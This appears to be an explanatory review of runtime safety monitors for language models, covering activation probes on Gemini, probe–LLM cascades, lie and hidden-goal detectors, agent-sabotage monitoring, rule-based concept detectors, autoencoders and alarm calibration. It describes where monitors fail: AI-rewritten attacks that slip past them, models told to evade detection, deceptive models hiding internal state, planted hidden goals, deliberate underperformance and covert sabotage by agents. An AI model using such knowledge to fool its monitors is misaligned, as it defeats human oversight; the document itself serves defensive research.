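The differences matter most for long prompts. Suppose that ordinary tokens score −2, ten consecutive suspicious tokens score 8 each, the alarm threshold is 0, and attention gives a suspicious token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary one. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one token scores 8 by accident and gets the same extra weight.

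| Method | Ten suspicious tokens in 40 | Ten suspicious tokens in 100,000 | One stray token in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 7.8 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Moving average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.0 | 8.0 | −1.0 |

All five methods catch the short attack. In the long prompt, the mean stays close to −2 and misses the attack. Attention misses it too, because the 99,990 ordinary tokens together have about 67 times the weight of the ten suspicious ones.

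The maximum catches the attack at any prompt length, but a single harmless token with a high score can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time. The rate would rise to about 10% at 100,000 tokens and about 59% at 900,000. Rolling means avoid many of these false alarms because several neighbouring tokens must score high together. The moving average offers less protection because the latest token always makes up half of it.

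### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes built for a commercial model. The Google DeepMind team wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a hard test because such requests closely resemble legitimate questions from people who defend computer systems.

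Their probes read a layer halfway through the model. All but the linear probes pass each token's activations through a small neural network, then combine the tokens with several "heads", each with its own learned weights. The probe they selected for further experiments has ten heads. It takes attention-weighted means over runs of ten tokens and uses the highest mean.

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They deliberately tested the probes on kinds of data that played no part in training or in setting the alarm threshold:

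| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts and short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long ordinary prompts and long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten by an AI model | no | no | yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The short ordinary prompts used to set the threshold were unrelated to programming, while those in the test were all about programming. The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. For the long attacks, the team inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

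To compare probes by a single number, they used a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on one set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of 1 point in misses on one set of attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, so even a low false alarm rate would affect many more harmless users than attackers.

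They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the threshold-setting data. For comparison, they asked three Gemini models to read the prompts and classify them. The table gives a selection of the results:

| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed rewritten attacks | Weighted error |
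|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
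| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.52% | 38.14% |

The results on long prompts were much like those in the worked example. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.88%. The maximum with 20 heads missed none but raised false alarms on 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts. The selected probe missed 3.03% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.23% of the ordinary prompts.

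Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. (Recalculating from the stated weights and individual error rates gives higher totals, about 3.1% for Flash and 3.6% for this variant, but Flash still has the lower error.) The error bars are wide, and the order depends on the weights. The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. With the earlier weight, the selected probe's error was 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%, but at those settings the probe missed about 70% of the rewritten attacks.

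The probes didn't beat the best language models overall, but they came close with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. Their efficiency seems to be a stronger argument for them than their accuracy.

Training on long prompts also solves the length problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. A better way of combining scores achieves nearly the same result with training on short examples alone.

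The team also used AlphaEvolve to search for better designs. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions that score best are kept. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived by itself at designs based on the maximum. The final one had a weighted error of 2.53%. Comparisons with this figure slightly favour AlphaEvolve, because its scoring included some long prompts that the team otherwise kept for the test.

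No probe in the study was reliable against hostile prompts. The selected probe missed only 2.41% of known jailbreaks but 42.46% of the attacks that an AI model had rewritten to get past a monitor. Even Flash missed a fifth of these. A low error rate on a fixed test set does not show that a probe will still work if an attacker optimises inputs against it or a developer trains a model against it.

### Calling in a language model only when the probe is unsure

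The probe takes so little compute that an operator can run it on every prompt and use the language model only for doubtful cases. This arrangement is a cascade with two thresholds. With thresholds of −3 and 4, for example, a prompt that scores −6 passes, one that scores 7 raises an alarm, and one that scores 1 goes to the language model for a decision.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which takes more compute. If the probe uses one ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model, and the 2% of prompts it passes on are of average length, the cascade uses 0.01% + 2% = 2.01% of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt.

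Kramár and colleagues found that, at roughly that cost, a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The cascade's error was lowest when it passed 8% of prompts to Flash, according to one part of their paper, or about 3%, according to another. Passing on more prompts made the results worse. A cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes, and a very high or very low probe score is sometimes more reliable than the language model's answer. However, the error bars overlap here too, so the cascade's lower error is less certain than its lower cost.

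A cascade can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes. If a hostile prompt scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never passes it to the language model. Google nevertheless used these findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

### What activations add to the text

A probe needs access to the model's internals, while a text monitor can be any classifier that reads the conversation. Whether the internals contain useful information that the text lacks depends a lot on the task and on how good the text monitor is.

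A good text monitor is slightly better than a probe on the model's activations at spotting harmful answers. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four probes on Qwen2.5-32B against two language models that read its answers. One was Qwen3Guard, a safety model with 4 billion weights. On complete answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.2% and Qwen3Guard 99.6%. The gap was wider when Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms. The best probe's false-alarm rate on the test data was 19.0%, and Qwen3Guard's was 5.6%.

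They also ran the monitors while the model was still writing, which matters if the operator wants to stop an answer early:

| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers with a false alarm | Typical point of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
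| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

The mean probe, which was best on complete answers, was slower and raised more false alarms than the rolling-mean probe. Qwen3Guard detected harmful answers most often and earliest, but it needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling-mean probe. That difference is so large that an operator might reasonably choose the rolling-mean probe despite its lower accuracy.

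Other studies report that probes far outperform text classifiers, but some of those text classifiers are very simple. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROCs of 87.8–93.1% for probes that recognise unsafe prompts, and 72.8% for the best text-only classifier. Its text-only methods included classifiers that use single words or pairs of words, which can't capture much of a sentence's meaning.

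Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used a stronger comparison. They reworded harmful requests to sound innocent and harmless ones to sound alarming, then trained classifiers for 15 language models. A linear probe that read the activations at the last token of the request had a median AUROC of 80.9%, compared with 75% for a word-count classifier trained on the same examples. Replacing the word counts with sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to represent a sentence's meaning, raised the text classifier's score to 79.4%, so most of the probe's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a weak text classifier.

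The probe kept an advantage only on requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 11 percentage points higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's and it was ahead on all 15 models. It needed 2,000 examples of each class to achieve this.

Mishra and colleagues also found that some probes mostly detect whether the model is about to refuse. They tested a published monitor called Latent Guard on activations from the last token before the model's reply. They set its threshold so that it flagged harmless requests as often as the models refused them. At that threshold, it caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. To find out what the monitor was measuring, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Its scores followed each model's decision, whereas a measure of harm should not depend on which model refused.

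Of the 38 monitors in the study, only those that tracked the refusal decision in this way clearly beat the models' refusals overall. Part of their gain was also not real, because the study identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. The researchers checked 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, and only 13 gave harmful help. A monitor that tracks refusal is of little use for the most dangerous requests, the ones the model is willing to answer.

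### When the text cannot show the problem

Suppose two models both deny having a hidden goal, and only one is lying. Their words are identical, so a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot tell them apart. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which lie detectors failed most often in such cases.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much more success. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half containing a statement that the model should know to be false. In nearly all of these, the falsehood is evident from the conversation itself, for example because the model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens at once. This probe had an AUROC of 99.5% on the identical denials, although it was trained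 on a different kind of example.

The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of eight models with planted goals, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't "believe" it has the goal until an example of the behaviour appears in the conversation. When they provided one, the AUROC rose to 93%.

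Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. When a free user asked, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, most likely because the goal was inactive in that setting. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have missed the goal.

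Hollinsworth and colleagues also monitored AI agents instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, their software added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" or a similar one, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On the SHADE-Arena test, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the gap was much larger. For the biggest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

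The comparison was slightly uneven because the text monitor could not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), while the probe read activations that may contain traces of the instruction to sabotage. The probe might be worse at detecting an agent that sabotages its work without being told to.

### Cheaper signals from inside the model

An operator may not need a probe even when the visible text isn't enough. A language model's next-token probabilities contain information that the chosen words don't show. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". On the eight models with planted goals, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The probes did better at catching sabotage by agents.

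Oldfield and colleagues found something similar when they tested ways to detect whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. They measured how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative, reasoning that a weak preference suggests the hint made the difference. This simple calculation had an AUROC of 92–96%, at most a few points below the monitors trained on the original activations. But on questions where a slight rewording changed the model's behaviour, its AUROC was up to 27.5 percentage points lower than on the other questions, while the trained monitors' performance dropped less.

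The model's output probabilities seem to be a better choice than probes for detecting false statements that a model makes by mistake. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the model's confidence in its output matched or beat probes in every model with more than 410 million weights. Probes could, however, give a warning before the model had written anything.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a monitor that stops an agent when its attempt at a task is likely to fail. On an online shopping task with a small Qwen model, a probe saved 41.6% by stopping early, while a monitor that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour saved 9.9%. Adding those features to the probe did not improve it further.

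### How many examples a probe needs

Real examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce, so engineers usually ask a language model to write them. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 such examples and measured when more stopped helping. The main tests used Google's Gemma 3 27B and three concepts:

| What the probe detects | Examples after which doubling the number gained at most 1 point of AUROC |
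|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 |
| Replies that could injure someone | 110–350 for three of the four language models that wrote the examples |
| Replies that follow the user's instruction | 350 or more |

The order was the same on three smaller models. Instruction-following needs more examples because it covers several very different failures, such as refusing without reason, ignoring a supplied document or embellishing a text. Checkervarty checked this by training a probe on one kind of example and testing it on the others. The AUROC was 98% for high-stakes situations, 86% for dangerous replies and 80% for instruction-following.

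Concepts differed little in how hard a single kind of example was to learn. A probe trained on one kind typically made half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 11 examples. If a concept has six kinds that each need 11 examples, an even mixture must contain 66 examples if the kinds have nothing in common, but only 11 if they are interchangeable. Instruction-following was close to the first case, with the mixture needing about five times as many examples as a single kind, and high-stakes situations were close to the second.

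More examples don't help if they are the wrong kinds. When the language model that wrote the examples received only a general description of instruction-following, the probe's average AUROC was still 71% after 590 examples. Probes trained on real examples from the test sources reached 98%, so the activations contained the necessary information.

These numbers are far smaller than the 153,000 training examples in *Telling FIBS*, where probes were still improving at that size. Those probes had to recognise many sorts of falsehood across 28 families of conversation, and some had far more adjustable weights than a linear probe. The two results are compatible because a few hundred examples can be enough for a narrow concept and a simple probe, while a general lie detector may need hundreds of thousands.

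A probe can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the trouble in its training examples. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that some deception probes react to text about deception as well as to deception itself. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) guards against this problem by comparing each attack with a matching example without the attack. Adding harmless examples that resemble the trouble to the training data should help a probe tell the two apart.

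Gaps in the training data may also explain some of the Gemini probes' errors. Only 41 of their 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe missed 26% of such attacks in the test. Its training data included no long attacks, but it missed only 3% of those in the test, presumably because a harmful request gets similar token scores whatever text surrounds it, and the probe can detect it as long as averaging doesn't dilute those scores. The harmful intent of a multi-turn attack may be clear only from several messages together, so a better way of combining token scores may not be enough to detect it.

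## Can readable rules be written over a model's activations?

A safety team can read an assertion in ordinary software and judge whether it is correct. A probe's weights are thousands of numbers, so when the probe raises a false alarm, nobody can find the mistake by reading them. Some researchers therefore train detectors for simple concepts, such as making a threat or discussing tax, and then write rules that combine the concepts. A rule can also combine evidence from several messages, which helps detect scams that develop over a long conversation.

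### A rule against phishing

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports that GAVEL was on the programme of Black Hat, a computer security conference. The hope is that organisations will share rules for it, as they already do for Snort, which detects network attacks, and YARA, which detects malicious software.

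GAVEL has detectors for 23 concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call "cognitive elements". Some cover the model telling a person to do something, such as click a link or send money. Others cover tasks (creating content), behaviours (posing as a human) or topics (personal information).

GPT-4.1 wrote a few hundred short texts for each element, such as threatening sentences, to train the detectors. When the researchers just fed these texts to the monitored model, its activations often had little to do with the element. They got better results by asking the model to think about the element while revising the text, and recording the output of its attention blocks as it wrote. They then trained a small network to give each run of five tokens a probability for every element.

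The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or opening harmful links, is:

alarm if *create content* AND (*tell someone to click or enter something* OR *tell someone to provide something* OR *personal information*)

Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank. When the model starts the draft, the element "create content" switches on, but this isn't enough to set off an alarm. When the model writes "click here to confirm your account number", a second element switches on and the alarm goes off. The operator can look up which elements caused the alarm and at which tokens.

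Anyone can also check the rule for faults. It doesn't mention deception, so an honest newsletter with a link to click would also satisfy it. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the rule both as a formula and in a more readable syntax, but the formula has "provide or give" where the readable version has "grant". A reader can spot this slip in a minute, but could not do the same with a slip in a probe's weights.

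In most of the tests, once an element had appeared, it stayed on for the rest of the conversation. If a model writes a birthday poem and later explains which button to click, it meets the phishing rule, although the two requests are unrelated. A rule without a NOT can only go from unmet to met, so false alarms become more likely as a conversation grows. A shorter memory would reduce false alarms but might miss scams that develop slowly.

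### How well the rules worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine rules on Mistral-7B. For each rule, they had 100 test conversations with the misuse and 500 harmless ones on a closely related subject. The table gives six of the results:

| Misuse | Rule | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | as above | 95% | 0% |
| Attack on a database | write a query AND faulty query syntax | 89% | 0% |
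| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation | 86% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics | 99% | 1% |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) | 100% | 1% |
| Online shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction | 90% | 4% |

Splitting misuse into elements seems to make alarms more precise. A classifier trained directly on misuse conversations raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. Its average false alarm rate across the nine categories was 7%, while GAVEL's was close to zero.

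GAVEL did worse on more ordinary conversations. Its false positive rate was 0.8% on DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues, but 8.8% on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. At the UltraChat rate, a service with a million such conversations a day would get 88,000 false alarms daily. The rate may be higher on UltraChat because chatbot users often ask for written content, which already meets half the conditions of several rules. The false positive rate for online shopping scams is uncertain because the paper gives it as 0%, 4% and 14% in different places.

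GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the detectors may have benefited from a shared style. Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran tests on some data from other sources, using elements and rules that an automated tool had written. In these tests, the detectors caught 91–98% of hate speech and political content but only 76% of phishing, and the researchers report no false positive rates. Although their training texts were in English, the detectors also caught 86–98% of four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin.

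For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same definitions and asked it to judge the text of each conversation. It caught about as many cases as GAVEL, roughly 94% on average. It did much worse when an attacker mixed the harmful text with unrelated chatter. Its detection of tax scams fell from 96% to zero, while GAVEL's stayed at 86%. Padding can't weaken GAVEL's elements because they stay on no matter how much chatter follows. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better on these mixed conversations.

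In another test, the attacker told the model that it was being monitored and should avoid detection. GAVEL then caught 71% of tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91%. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for ways to keep particular elements switched off.

GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds Mistral-7B took per token, or about 0.7%. The training texts and rules also worked with three other models of 4 to 8 billion weights, but each model needs its own detectors because its activations are different. An operator can change a rule without retraining if the new version uses only existing elements.

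### Features from a sparse autoencoder

GAVEL can only use concepts that somebody thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates without labels. It describes an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength f:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

where b is a constant vector. Training keeps the sum close to x while allowing only a few strengths to differ from zero. The directions are called features. Suppose x has two values and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could describe the state (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, but 2 of the third is sparser. An autoencoder can therefore have far more features than the activation vector has values.

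The features start out as numbered directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate the feature most and ask for a description. They then test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested whether such features make better monitors. Working at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, they tried to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token.

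They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with a plain probe on the last token and with a "prompted probe". For the prompted probe, the model processes the text again, followed by a question such as whether the passage contains violence, and the probe reads the activations just before the answer. The simplest alternative used no probe, only how much more likely the model was to answer "Yes" than "No".

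| Monitor | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | almost none | needs many examples |
| Autoencoder probe | training on about 144 billion tokens, then little in use | generally better than a plain probe, except on sentiment with few examples |
| Prompted probe | a second reading of the text | best with few examples |
| Asking the model | a second reading of the text | a strong baseline, but much worse than probes at spotting wrong answers |

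Extra computation therefore mostly makes up for a shortage of labelled examples. With enough examples, the prompted and autoencoder probes performed about equally well, and combining them did not substantially improve performance.

The second reading takes less compute if the question comes after the text. Suppose an operator checks a conversation of 2,000 tokens for ten kinds of trouble, with a question of 40 tokens for each. If the questions came first, the model would read the conversation ten times, once after each question, for a total of 20,400 tokens. With the questions at the end, it reads the conversation once and then each question, which makes 2,400 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found this order almost as accurate as putting the questions first.

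In two of four tests, in which the language or the format of the text changed, autoencoder probes transferred worse than plain probes that were similarly accurate on familiar data. Prompted probes always did at least as well as plain ones. But a prompted probe relies on the monitored model to process the question, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model could learn to hide its state when it recognises the prompt. They also note that a much smaller moderation model, trained for the purpose on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

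A weighted sum of 1,000 features is hardly more readable than a plain probe. For detecting harassment, though, ten features did nearly as well when there were plenty of training examples. A person could read the descriptions of ten features and object to one that seems irrelevant, provided the descriptions are accurate.

### Are the named parts dependable?

A rule that refers to a feature assumes that the feature is a real and stable part of the model. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and paired their features one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Google's Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched their partners after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders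 trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference.

An autoencoder can divide the same activations into features in many ways, and more than one of these can reconstruct the activations well. This need not cause problems for a monitor while its autoencoder stays fixed. But if the operator retrains the autoencoder, for instance after a model update, a rule may refer to a feature that no longer exists. GAVEL avoids this problem because training texts define each element, so an operator can use them to rebuild that element's detector for a new model.

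Another problem is feature absorption, in which other features take over part of a concept from its main feature. If a "threat" feature stays off for legal threats because a "lawsuit" feature has absorbed them, a rule that uses only the "threat" feature will miss them. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data does not consistently reduce absorption.

A rule could instead refer to the model's neurons, which need no autoencoder. For years, most researchers thought this impractical because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The idea has become more plausible because Arora and colleagues found that neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and because of an essay Nick Cammarata published in October 2026. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. According to Hindustan Times, he now finds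 one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that, for the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that 90% of neuron poles have one main meaning and another 7% do two related jobs.

thezvi warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The audit of Qwen is also preliminary, and Cammarata had yet to publish the technical paper behind it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

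One of Cammarata's examples shows why the definition matters for rules. A neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one idea that grew offshoots during training. That may accurately describe how the neuron developed, but a rule that used the neuron to detect home repairs could raise false alarms on other words containing "iy".

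Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion pairs of them, too many for anyone to review. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a near-perfect "brain scan" that supervises deployed models in real time, though it allows that Cammarata may be wrong about what the findings mean. Such a scan would need to account for how neurons act together, which a list of their separate meanings doesn't show.

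### Turning an activation into text

Another approach uses a language model to describe each activation in words, without a fixed list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of the monitored model. The first writes a short explanation of an activation vector h, and the second tries to reconstruct h from that explanation alone, producing a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance |h − ĥ|², so explanations that preserve more information about h score better.

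This score doesn't directly reward truth or readable English. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The explanations have helped researchers understand some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

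Anthropic also tested the method on a model in which it had planted a hidden motive. An AI agent investigating the model without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts when it could read the explanations, and in less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

However, the explanations often contain invented details. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a historical record that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more often right than specific claims, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's internal state. An investigator has time to look for other evidence, as with the faulty training data,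 whereas a runtime monitor may have to decide within a second whether to stop an answer.

The computation required is an even bigger obstacle to constant checking. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and the network that writes it is as large as the monitored model. Explaining one activation for every token would therefore take roughly 500 times as much computation as generating the model's answer. A 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining anything much longer impractical.

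Checking only a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss short events. The researchers checked 50 random tokens per response for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, this method found such signs less often than they appeared in Claude's written reasoning, apparently because the suspicion took up only a small part of a response of several thousand tokens. If 20 tokens out of 5,000 contain the evidence, a random sample of 50 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. A probe or rule that needs little compute could choose the tokens instead, so that the more compute-intensive explanations are used only for cases it has already flagged.

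## How is an alarm threshold set, and does it hold in use?

Any monitor that produces a score needs an alarm threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how rare bad exchanges are. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are bad, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Catching the other ten bad exchanges would barely raise that share. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

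If π is the share of cases that are bad, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to attacks on computers. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20 and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

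*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the detection rules, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. More accurate matching would not have removed those alerts.

Serious trouble may be just as rare in AI systems. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI checked tens of millions of coding sessions by its internal agents over five months, using a monitor that doesn't read activations. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

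Tests of monitors usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. (An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email.) Attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors, which reads records of the agent's tool calls, had an AUROC of 87.9%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If half the sessions were attacks, its precision would be about 80%. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

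This arithmetic is why Google gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when it compared its Gemini probes.

### How many harmless examples a guarantee needs

To limit false alarms, an operator needs calibration data, which are harmless examples that played no part in training the monitor. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm only if a new case scores higher than all m calibration examples. None of those examples would have raised an alarm, but the true false positive rate is not zero. If a share p of all harmless cases score above some level, the chance that m independent examples all miss that region is (1 − p)^m. Setting this chance to 5% gives

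p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With 69 examples, the operator can be 95% confident that the actual false positive rate is no higher than 4.25%. With 23 examples, the limit is 12.2%. When the number of examples, m, is large, the limit is close to 3/m.

| Promised limit on false positives | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 0.009%, the rate that made half the alarms correct in the opening example, takes about 33,000 harmless examples. Harmless traffic is plentiful, but somebody has to check that it is harmless. If one harmful case with a very high score gets into the calibration data, its score becomes the threshold, and the monitor misses every harmful case that scores lower.

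Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this guarantee with a weaker one that holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A new harmless case has a 1/(m + 1) chance of scoring higher than all m harmless calibration examples, so 19 examples are enough for an average false-alarm rate of 5%, and 999 for 0.1%. But an operator has only one calibration set, and with 19 examples the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 5% more than a third of the time.

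Neither guarantee covers recall, the share of bad cases a monitor catches. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated monitors on two collections of harmful conversations, using scores from classifiers that read the text. False alarms stayed within the limit on both. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection, where the classifier had been trained for the task, but less than 80% in the other. An operator can instead calibrate the threshold on bad examples to guarantee a minimum recall, but this does not limit false alarms.

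### Four probes with a false-alarm budget

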